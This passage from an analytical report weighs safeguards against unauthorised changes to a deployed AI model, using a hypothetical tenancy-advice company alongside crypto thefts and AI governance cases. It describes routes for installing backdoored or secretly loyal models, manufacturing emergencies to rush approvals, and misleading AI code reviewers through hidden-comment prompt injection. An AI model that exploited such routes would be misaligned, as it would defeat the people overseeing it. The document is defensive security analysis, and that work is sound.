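| 2-of-3 | 0.0298% | About 0.23% |
| 3-of-5 | About 0.00099% | About 0.20% |

Going from one holder to 2-of-3 still cuts the risk to about a fifth, so a second approver is worth having despite the shared cause. Moving to 3-of-5 makes separate failures 30 times rarer but lowers the total by only about an eighth, because adding signers cannot bring the total below s, the risk from the shared cause. Fennick would do much better to keep three signers and halve s, which would bring the total down to about 0.13 per cent.

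Nobody knows the value of s for a real company, but Fennick can still look for shared causes. Its signers might all reset their passwords through the same administrator, for example. Recruitment can be a shared cause too. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* describes North Korean agents who take jobs at crypto projects under false identities and, in several documented cases, have helped to steal from their employers. If one careless recruiter hired two of Fennick's signers, both might be agents from the start, which would be enough to satisfy a 2-of-3 rule.

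### Approving weights that nobody can read

Suppose Fennick's safety lead gets a request to sign version 14 of the tenancy assistant. The ticket gives a hash and says "update for new eviction rules, all tests passed". She can confirm that the hash matches the file in the registry but, like the charities, she can't learn from that what the model will say to a tenant.

Both signers read the same ticket. Its "all tests passed" message comes from a program that a release engineer maintains, so anyone who can edit that program can deceive both signers with one change, much as the attackers did at Bybit. The engineer might also have tested version 13 twice by mistake, in which case both signers would be relying on the same faulty test run.

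For crypto transactions there is a fairly good technical remedy. Blockaid sells an automated co-signer that simulates the raw transaction, without relying on what the signer's screen shows, and refuses to sign if the result would break a rule. A rule against handing administrator powers to an unknown account would have rejected the Drift transaction, if Drift had required the co-signer's approval. Blockaid has a product to sell, and someone at the customer still writes the rules and can use a designated override. But the principle is sound, because a computer can work out the effect of such a transaction in advance from its code and the state of the blockchain.

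The same method would work for some of the changes at Fennick. A program can reliably detect when a new configuration file turns off a filter, adds a name to the permission list or points the servers at a different model, but it can't reliably detect the effect of a weight update. The approvers of a weight update are also less able to see its effect for themselves than the signers of a payment, so they need to be more independent.

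Fennick could get some of that independence by having its safety lead fetch the exact file awaiting approval onto a machine that the platform administrator doesn't control, compute the hash there, and ask the model a private set of questions. She should write the questions herself and keep them from the release engineers, who might otherwise train the model to pass them, intentionally or not. This would catch a swapped file, a false test report and many ordinary faults, but probably not a backdoor. It would take her perhaps half a day per release, which Fennick could manage monthly but not daily.

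### Tying an approval to one action and a deadline

A signature should also be useless for anything except the change that the signer checked. "The safety lead approves the new release" is a poor form of approval, because someone could alter the release after she has agreed to it. GitHub has a setting that cancels earlier approvals when somebody adds new commits to a proposed change, which deals with the same problem for code. For a model, the message that each signer signs could contain:

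1. the hashes of everything the change will install, including any adapter, system prompt and filter settings
2. the action and the place, such as "replace version 13 with version 14 on the production servers"
3. a number that the servers will accept only once
4. a time after which the servers will refuse the approval
5. the version of the list of signers in force when she signed.

The first two items prevent anyone from using her signature to install a different file or put the right file in the wrong place. The single-use number prevents anyone from reinstalling version 14 next year with an old approval. The fifth item cancels all outstanding approvals when the signers change, as happened to the attackers' first set of approvals at Drift on 27 March.

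Binding each approval to an exact transaction would not have helped Drift, because its signers had approved exact transactions without knowing what they did. A deadline would have helped more, because the attackers would have had to deceive two people within a short time of each other and act immediately. BlockSec recommends approvals that expire or that the signer can revoke, and higher approval thresholds where signatures remain valid after signing. Drift says in its relaunch plan that it has removed the option of long-lasting approvals. It also plans to add timelocks with alerts and give each signer a dedicated device.

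Short approval deadlines conflict with public waiting periods. If charities have eight days to test version 14 and approvals lapse after two hours, Fennick can never release anything. It could let approvals last nine days, but that would give an attacker nine days to use a signature obtained by deception. It would be better to collect one set of signatures to start the wait and a second, short-lived set to install the model at the end. The signers could then change their minds after hearing from the charities.

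Like the signatures, the deadline binds everyone at Fennick except the platform administrator, who controls the servers that check it.

### Approvers with the same boss

If approvers will do as they are told, nobody has to deceive them. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, develops the broadest version of this worry. Someone who wants to seize power today needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can refuse. Davidson and his co-authors argue that advanced AI could remove that check by doing those people's work. They are especially concerned that the head of an AI company or a government could have models trained to be secretly loyal to that leader.

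That leader would need to get the altered model past the company's approval rules. If one chief executive can promote or dismiss every approver, her order can influence all of them at once, just as the false screen at Bybit misled all the signers. The order may be worse, because the signers at Bybit would have stopped if they had noticed the deception, while an employee who recognises an improper order may still carry it out.

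Employees do sometimes refuse orders, and each extra signature required gives another person the chance to refuse. Suppose the founder of Fennick wants to release a model that quietly favours a landlord who has invested in the company. She is one of three signers and needs one of the other two to agree. If each of them has a separate 50 per cent chance of refusing (an invented figure), she gets her way 75 per cent of the time. If she isn't a signer and needs two of three employees, she gets her way 50 per cent of the time. Removing her from the list therefore helps, but it doesn't make her employees independent of her. If she can also replace anyone who refuses, she can keep trying until she has the signatures.

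Defenders of internal approval can also point out that an order leaves witnesses. An employee who signs under pressure may later talk to a journalist or a regulator, and a chief executive who expects this may never give the order. This seems right for a scandalous change at a company with a few hundred engineers. It is less convincing when only two people need to know, when their contracts forbid them to talk, or when the change looks like an ordinary commercial decision. Davidson et al. would add that fewer people need to know as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

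The more direct answer is to give one signature to somebody the chief executive can't dismiss, which at Fennick might be the charities' association. If the association refused nine out of ten such changes and Fennick also needed two of its three employees to sign, the founder's chance of getting one approved would fall from 50 per cent to 5. The association would need its own copy of the model and somebody competent to test it, or it would be approving the same unread ticket as everyone else. It could also delay a legitimate release for weeks.

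Davidson and his co-authors' argument about approvals applies wherever the person with the strongest reason to want a bad change also controls the careers of the people who have to approve it, as is normal in a company. It therefore applies to Fennick, even though its founder is more likely to want a cheaper model than to attempt a coup, and its assistant, which explains tenancy law, is much less powerful than the AI they have in mind.

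### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer has no career to protect, never gets tired, and can read every line of every change, which few human reviewers do. Claude helps to review Anthropic's routine code changes, but it also wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). This self-reported figure doesn't cover who reviewed the code.

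If the same model writes a change and reviews it, it may miss the same flaws both times. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer catches 80 of every 100 flaws in code written by people, but only 40 of every 100 left by a copy of itself. Then 60 flaws in every 100 get through, while a company that had tested the reviewer only on code written by people would expect only 20.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that language models tended to rate their own summaries above those of others, even where human judges saw no difference in quality. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges also favoured other models similar to themselves, and that the mistakes of more capable models were becoming more alike. A reviewer model from another company may therefore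 be less independent than it appears.

There is also evidence that a model can be a good reviewer of a related model's work, particularly if it has been trained for that job. In *LLM Critics Help Find LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. It caught more bugs than human contractors hired to review the code, although it also reported some that did not exist. These experiments all used models much older than the ones now writing Anthropic's code, and they mostly dealt with unintentional errors, so they are weak evidence about a model that someone has deliberately altered.

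Blockaid describes its automated co-signer as immune to social engineering, which is plausible for a program that applies fixed rules to a simulated result. But a language model is vulnerable to prompt injection, for instance through a comment hidden in a file. If one copy of a model writes a change and another reviews it, a comment that misleads the first may well mislead the other, and an attacker can test the attack privately on another copy.

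At Fennick, an AI reviewer would be most useful before the human signers look at a change. It could flag a line that turns off a filter so that the safety lead could ask about it. Fennick should not count the AI reviewer's report as one of the two signatures while the platform administrator can edit the reviewer's instructions.

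## Whether urgent changes should skip the safeguards

Suppose Fennick's safety lead learns on a Friday evening that the assistant is giving tenants the wrong deadline for answering an eviction notice. A release engineer has a corrected version ready within an hour. But if Fennick has adopted joint approval and a public delay, two people must sign the new version and the charities must have eight days to test it. By then some tenants will have missed the real deadline.

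Approvals and delays slow needed repairs as much as they slow attacks. The third dispute is therefore about emergency access, a recorded way to skip the normal approvals or delays when something urgent happens.

### The case for speed

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard included a criterion called "rapid remediation". The company had to show that it would find and fix any compromise of a deployed model promptly enough to keep the model from meaningfully helping an attacker cause a catastrophe. One such compromise is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic aimed to strengthen its classifiers against a new jailbreak "within days to weeks", depending on the threat. A safeguard that delays every filter change by seven days could use up all of that time and cause a company to fail a safety standard.

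Sometimes a company has only hours to make a change. The 18-day outage of June 2026 affected Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and barred all foreign nationals from using either model, effective immediately. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. If it had required every change to wait a week, including switching a model off, it would have violated the order for that week.

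Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and redeployed Fable 5 on 1 July. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Customers might have accepted that to get the model back, but they could not test the classifier first.

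### The easiest way in

The argument for limiting emergency routes comes from the test for unilateral power, which counts the people needed on the easiest path. If one person can open the emergency route, the count is one, however strict the ordinary route is. A thief with a stolen login could mark her change "urgent" and skip an eight-day public queue. At Drift, every change was in effect an emergency change, because the attackers needed only two approvals and faced no delay.

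An attacker can also create the emergency. Someone who wanted to install a poisoned model at Fennick could first break the current one, perhaps with a faulty settings file, and then offer the poisoned version as the repair. Under pressure to restore the service, the approvers would probably read less carefully than usual. Honest staff can make this easier by using the emergency route too often to save time, because after 30 such requests in a year, nobody will look hard at the next one.

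### What a delay costs and saves

No company has published the figures needed to decide whether urgent changes should skip the safeguards, but an example with invented numbers shows which figures matter. Suppose a service has six urgent flaws a year, and each causes its users 1 unit of harm for every day it stays unrepaired. Delaying each repair by seven days would then cause 6 × 7 × 1 = 42 units of harm a year.

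Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance each year of a malicious update that would cause a loss of 10,000 units, or an average of 100 units a year. If people watching the queue catch 60 per cent of such updates during the delay, the delay saves an average of 60 units a year and is worth having. If they catch only 30 per cent, it saves 30 units, and users would be better off without it. The delay breaks even when they catch 42 per cent.

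An emergency route for all six repairs would remove the cost of waiting, but attackers could use it too. The table gives the average yearly harm under each rule:

| Rule | 60% of queued attacks caught | 30% caught |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 100 | 100 |
| Delay without exceptions | 82 | 112 |
| Delay with an emergency route that one attack in five uses | 52 | 76 |
| Delay with an emergency route that every attack uses | 100 | 100 |

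An emergency route is therefore very useful if attackers find it hard to use. If every attack goes through it, the delay does not protect the service. With 60 per cent detection, the route does more harm than good once more than 70 per cent of attacks go through it.

For weight updates, the true detection rate may well be near the lower figure, because testers can't read weights and a hidden trigger may never come up in testing. That seems to be a reason not to delay them. But an urgent repair often doesn't need new weights for the main model. Anthropic's repair was a classifier, and OpenAI first responded to the flattering GPT-4o update with a new system prompt, which Willison (2025) described as a temporary fix.

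Suppose Fennick can reduce the harm from each flaw to a quarter of a unit a day by such means while the new weights wait. The delay then causes 10.5 units of harm a year instead of 42, and is worthwhile even if people catch only 30 per cent of attacks. This is the best argument for letting administrators use some powers quickly and others only slowly.

### The Arbitrum Security Council

For several years, Arbitrum, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, has let urgent changes skip its usual vote. Holders of its token vote on ordinary changes. They also elect a Security Council of 12 people, any nine of whom can replace the network's programs immediately.

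The security firm OpenZeppelin, which has a seat on the council, examined this power soon after the Bybit theft in its report *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*. The council protected more than $14 billion at the time, and OpenZeppelin calculated that an attacker could spend $1 billion on compromising each member and still make a profit. The fast route and the slow one, which has a three-day wait, both need nine signatures, so an attacker who had nine would always choose the fast route.

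The council used its emergency power in April 2026. Thieves had stolen about $292 million from a project called Kelp DAO, and part of the money was in an account on Arbitrum. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council's public notice, describes what it did in a single indivisible operation:

1. It replaced a program that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could send a transaction in somebody else's name.
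2. It used this version to move about 30,766 ether, Ethereum's currency, out of the thief's account to an address where the money would stay until Arbitrum's voters decided what to do with it.
3. It put the original program back.

The notice gives the time of the council's action as 11:26 p.m. on 21 April. That date is probably a day late, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. Eastern time on the 21st.

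The council made this change, which it called a freeze, by replacing a program with one that could have acted for any account. Robby Greenfield, who replied to the notice on Arbitrum's forum, supported the rescue but pointed out that nothing limited the power to recovering stolen money. Another participant praised the council for having authority only "within a narrow scope". Greenfield is right about the power, because the same nine people who used it narrowly here could have used it for almost anything.

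OpenZeppelin's report considered limiting the council to a veto. Attackers who captured it could then block upgrades but not install a malicious one. But the council could no longer patch a flaw or stop a theft in progress. Attackers might submit so many proposals at once that the council missed a dangerous one, and compromised members could freeze the network's development by vetoing everything. The report recommended keeping the emergency powers for now. It suggested moving to a veto after Arbitrum had automatic threat detection and built-in safety limits, less money at risk, and a record of handling incidents through its ordinary voting system.

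OpenZeppelin has an interest in the answer, since a veto-only council would reduce its power. Still, the April theft supports its argument about speed. A veto couldn't have stopped the theft, because the thief didn't need to propose an upgrade to move the money.

The rescue is much weaker evidence that the power is worth its risk. It saved $71 million, about 0.5 per cent of the $14 billion at risk in the report. If the power to replace programs immediately adds more than half a percentage point to the yearly chance of losing everything, one such rescue a year would not offset that risk. Nobody knows how much it adds, and the amount at risk has probably changed since the report.

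Fennick has less reason than Arbitrum to combine freezing with replacement, because it can stop its assistant without installing anything. But a secret replacement is a greater danger at Fennick, which has no public blockchain to record one.

### Fast to pause, slow to replace

A pause stops the service from answering but doesn't change its answers, as replacing the weights could. *Secure Multisig Best Practices*, by engn33r, Piña and colleagues, suggests that groups sharing control of blockchain accounts give some accounts a limited role such as "pauser" without making them full owners. Fennick could give each of its five employees a login that can only switch the assistant off, while new weights would still need two signatures and eight days. A thief who stole one of these logins could cause an outage but couldn't give a tenant false advice.

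The pause has to stop the whole assistant. Pausing only the safety filter while the model kept answering would change the service, so Fennick should treat that as a replacement.

People who can pause the assistant can abuse that power to deny service. A landlord with eviction hearings on Monday might pay an employee to switch the assistant off for the weekend. Each extra login that can pause it makes a wrongful pause more likely. Fennick might accept that risk when the result is an outage, but not when it is a poisoned model. It could also let any two signers lift a pause immediately. An automatic restart after 24 hours would be simpler, but it could bring a dangerous model back while the signers were still investigating.

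Anthropic's dispute with the US government was partly about who may order a pause and on what grounds. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and said the order gave no specific details of the government's concern. It later reported that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same attack demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this view, but it also said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. Its complaint was therefore about how the government had used that power.

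It can be reasonable to stop a system quickly but restart it slowly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. If Fennick restarted its assistant without correcting the eviction deadline, the pause would only have delayed the harm.

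### Going back to approved weights

A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one. If the servers accept only versions that signers have already approved, an administrator can use a rollback to choose among old models but not to introduce a new one. When Fennick's signers approve version 14, they could also approve version 13 as a fallback for the next 60 days, so that nobody would have to collect signatures during an emergency.

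Rolling back a model update can restore flaws that the update had reduced. In late October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its length-adjusted score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. If OpenAI returned to the earlier version to reduce the errors, it would probably bring back some of the flattery.

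Fennick's signers should remove a version from the fallback list as soon as they learn of a serious flaw in it. They could keep the newest filter when they restore an older model, but someone would need to test that combination beforehand.

Large companies also need computing power to keep old models ready. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), OpenAI generally retires models that are two generations old to free computing power for newer ones. A retired model may still be in storage, but the company would need to find machines to run it before it could serve users again. This matters much less for Fennick because its model is small.

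### Emergency access with an end date

Sometimes neither a pause nor a rollback is enough. If a new law changed the eviction deadline, version 13 gives the wrong date too, and the charities may need the assistant over the weekend. Fennick could then allow emergency access on these terms:

1. The engineer states her reason and the exact change she wants to make.
2. An alert goes to the safety lead and the charities' association through an account that the engineer can't edit.
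3. She gets access to one system for two hours.
4. The servers undo her change after three days unless the usual signers approve it.
5. Someone who took no part in the change reviews it within a week and sends the charities a report.

The fourth term is easy to forget, but an adapter that an engineer loads during her two hours of access keeps running after that access expires. The review may deter an employee who knows that colleagues will question her, but it won't deter a thief using her login, and it can't restore a home that a tenant has already lost. None of these terms binds the platform administrator while she controls the servers.

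Several people on Arbitrum's forum asked for similar rules after the April rescue. They wanted the council to publish what counts as an emergency, state who may request action, and release a report after each use. ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026) quotes Arbitrum's statement that the council had acted with input from law enforcement about the thief's identity. In its notice, the council explained the technical steps but gave no general criteria for using the power again.

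Anthropic has proposed criteria for one kind of emergency, the discovery of a jailbreak. After the Fable 5 outage, it began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic would begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. A written scale makes it harder to treat minor problems as urgent, though somebody still has to score each case under pressure.

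### More signatures to skip the wait

A company can also make urgent changes harder to approve than ordinary ones. engn33r and colleagues recommend requiring two more signatures than usual to skip a timelock, a mandatory delay before a change takes effect. An attacker who had deceived just enough signers for an ordinary change would still have to wait out the delay, during which others might notice.

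This works better for large groups. If each signer is reachable 95 per cent of the time (an invented figure), a group that normally needs four of seven signatures would need six, and could get them about 96 per cent of the time. A group that normally needs three of five would need all five, and could get them only about 77 per cent of the time. Regular emergency drills, which the guidance also recommends, would show whether the real figure is close to 95 per cent.

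Another way to improve availability, proposed in OpenZeppelin's report, is to let an organisation on Arbitrum's council give up to three of its staff the power to sign alone. This might provide cover around the clock, but an attacker would then need to compromise only one of the three to get that organisation's vote.

Fennick has three signers and normally needs two of them, so it can't follow the "plus two" rule, which would require four. It could require all three instead, and could reach them all about 86 per cent of the time. If one of them doesn't answer on the Friday evening, Fennick can pause the assistant and email the charities the correct deadline.

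## What outsiders can check

Suppose Fennick adopts every rule it can afford. Two people sign each model, the charities get eight days to test it, and most staff logins can only pause the assistant. The charities still have only Fennick's word that it follows these rules. Regulators and customers of much larger companies are in the same position. A fourth dispute is over whether they should accept a company's own account of its key controls.

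The people who write a company's account of its controls are often the ones whose power it describes, and they can leave things out without lying. For instance, xAI's published prompts never contained the line that xAI blamed for Grok's failure in July 2025. Companies still have a reasonable case for being believed, because their staff know the systems better than any visitor does, and a false statement can lose them customers and bring lawsuits.

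### What an assurance report tests

Many customers rely on assurance reports, in which an outside firm assesses a company's controls. In May 2025 Anthropic listed several it held, including SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001.

For a SOC 2 report, a company describes its system and its controls, and an accounting firm tests them against criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. The security criteria cover who gets access and how the company approves changes. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often six or twelve months.

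To test privileged access, an auditor might take the list of administrator accounts and check that a manager approved each one and that staff who left no longer have one. To test change management, the auditor might pick 25 changes from the year's list and look for a ticket, a test result and a second person's approval for each.

The two ISO standards cover management, so a certifier checks that the company has a working process for choosing its controls, applying them and correcting failures.

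| Assurance | Privileged access and changes | What outsiders normally get |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The auditor tests the company's own controls, often on samples | The full report, but only under a confidentiality agreement |
| ISO 27001 (information security) | The standard lists controls on both, and the company must justify any it leaves out | A certificate that states its scope |
| ISO 42001 (management of AI) | More about policies, risk assessments and responsibilities than about logins | A certificate that states its scope |

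A sample is decent evidence that a control usually works, but poor evidence that nobody gets around it. Suppose staff at a hypothetical company made 1,000 changes in a year and skipped approval for five of them. A random sample of 25 changes would miss all five about 88 per cent of the time. An auditor would have to examine about 450 changes for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Even a check of all 1,000 would miss a change that was never listed. If Fennick's platform administrator sends an adapter straight to a running server, she creates no ticket or repository entry, so the auditor can't sample the change. A careful auditor would also read the review rule's settings, and might notice that the rule doesn't apply to administrators. But to conclude that no bypass exists, the auditor would have to work backwards from the running model, as in the test for unilateral power. The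 auditor could then ask an administrator, acting alone, to try replacing a test model, though the result would hold only until somebody changed the system.

Anthropic held these certifications while it still had bypasses to remove. A company can pass an audit with such exceptions if it manages them well enough. Anthropic also said that outside auditors of its first ASL-3 design had made important suggestions, but it did not list them.

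SOC 2 reports often leave out the cloud provider too. Under this approach, called the carve-out method, the company names the provider and the reader has to get the provider's own report. Fennick's charities could therefore read a clean report on Fennick that didn't cover the cloud provider that owns the machines Fennick uses.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

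The law doesn't define "unreleased". If the word describes the model, the duty ends when the company offers the model to customers, which is when a swap would start to harm them. If it describes the weights, the duty continues after launch, because a company that serves a closed model never releases the weights. The second reading seems more sensible, since a closed model's weights are just as worth stealing after launch. The clause doesn't mention system prompts or filters.

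SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection. The company chooses its practices, publishes them in a framework and must then follow them. It breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The company may redact the framework to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also report certain incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Unauthorised modification of a model's weights must be reported only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a swapped model that caused people to lose their homes but injured no one would probably not qualify.

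The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to ensure adequate cybersecurity for those models. The general-purpose AI code of practice (2025) sets out one way to comply, and its details bind only the companies that sign it. Signatories must maintain the security measures until they publish the weights for download or delete them, so the code covers closed models in service. They must include insiders among the threats they guard against, and the measures include background checks on people who could get read or write access to the weights.

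The code's security commitment is mainly about theft and unauthorised access. It exempts any model less capable than one that anybody can download. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little, but swapping such a model for another could harm its users just as much. Signatories give their full framework to the EU's AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, with sensitive parts removed, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

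Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly outside audit from 2028, but SB 53 has no such requirement. How much these audits reveal about administrator keys will depend on the standard auditors use. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own framework can't be stricter than that framework. If the framework deals only with theft, the company could pass even though one engineer can still replace the model.

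Fennick is far too small to be covered by SB 53, and lightly retraining another developer's model is very unlikely to make it a provider of a systemic-risk model under EU law. Its charities therefore have to rely on their contract.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside an AI company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. They could, in principle, find access paths that one person can use alone and that an auditor's sample misses.

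Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

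OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Fennick's charities would ask who can change the model they use, and the table compares the announced tasks with that question.

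| Evaluator | Announced task | Would it cover administrator rights? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Possibly, as part of its practices |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | No |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Not directly |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | Not directly |
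| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | No |

These tasks mostly examine how the models might behave, rather than staff's power to alter them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's assessors may receive source code and access to monitoring systems where their work needs it. An assessor might therefore come across a weak deployment rule by chance. Neither company has announced that an evaluator will count the people who can replace a deployed model.

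Restrictions on talking to staff matter because staff know about informal workarounds, such as an old login that everyone uses when the release system breaks. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

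Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. That conclusion is hard to dispute on the published terms, though OpenAI calls the arrangement a first phase.

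Anthropic compares the embedded evaluators in its programme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people at an AI company will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

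Short visits can be productive if the visitors are allowed to attack the controls. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found vulnerabilities. Both exercises concerned AI agents, but the same method would suit the controls on administrator keys. Two testers given an ordinary engineer's login and three weeks to try to replace a harmless test model would probably learn more about ways around the controls than an auditor who reviews a sample of tickets.

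### Comparing a service with published weights

If a model's weights are public, users can run a test without the company's help. They run their own copy and compare its answers with the service's. The answers won't match word for word, because models usually choose among likely words at random, so the test looks for a difference between two sets of answers:

1. The tester sends the same prompts many times to her own copy and to the service.
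2. She computes a score for how much the two sets of answers differ.
3. She mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and computes the score again. She repeats this perhaps 1,000 times.
4. If the real score is higher than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, she concludes that the service is not running the model as published.

An honest service would fail this test about one time in 20, so a single failure calls for a repeat.

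Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing*. On models altered in known ways, it had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent with an average of only ten answers per prompt. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The answers of 11 differed from those of Meta's published weights, so their customers were not getting quite the model that Meta had released. That doesn't show that anybody tampered with those 11, since a provider may compress a model to save money.

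*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text are weak at detecting subtle changes such as compression, and providers who send only some requests to a substitute model. If a service used another model for one request in 20, a tester who collected 500 answers would have only about 25 from the substitute. A model altered to misbehave only when someone mentions a certain landlord would probably pass such tests, as it would pass the charities' own.

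The charities can't run this test on Fennick, because only the base model is public and Fennick's extra training changes the answers. Customers of fully closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 can't run it either, because they have no public weights to compare with. They could save a set of answers today and compare them with next month's. This might show that something had changed, but not whether the company had approved the change. An embedded evaluator could collect the first set of answers inside the company, from the approved weights, and test the public service against it later.

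### Proofs for closed models

Cryptography may eventually let customers check a closed model directly. In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights, and can then prove that those weights generated a particular reply. A customer can check the proof without seeing the weights and, unlike with a statistical test, needs only a single reply.

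Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports measurements for a Llama model with 400 billion parameters. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) was about 18.8 megabytes, and checking it took about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model in vLLM, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

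A customer could reduce the work of proving replies by requesting proofs for only a few, chosen at random after they arrive. If a tenth of the replies came from a different model, 20 such requests would have about an 88 per cent chance of detecting the substitution, but a single poisoned reply would probably go undetected.

FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype for proving which AI model wrote a reply, isn't ready for customers to rely on. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that it handles at most 1,024 tokens, far less than a real conversation, and that it covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and doesn't choose words at random. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* adds that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched that version's top choice at every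 word, although nobody had substituted a model. A provider would therefore have to change how it serves the model before customers could demand exact proofs. Anthropic has announced no plan to add FlashProve to Claude.

Even a perfect proof would only link a reply to a commitment. Anyone who can publish a new commitment without someone else's approval can still change the model, as can anyone with the same control over the list of accepted measurements on attested hardware. The proof also wouldn't show that a separate safety filter was on.

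### Whether publishing controls helps attackers

Anthropic withholds some safety information mainly because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. For example, it did not publish details of the threats it had prioritised under ASL-3, to avoid encouraging attempts at misuse.

The commercial reason, protecting trade secrets, deserves less weight than the security one because the number of people needed to replace a model is hardly one. Reuters, in the report carried by CNA, found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, although Anthropic later became more flexible.

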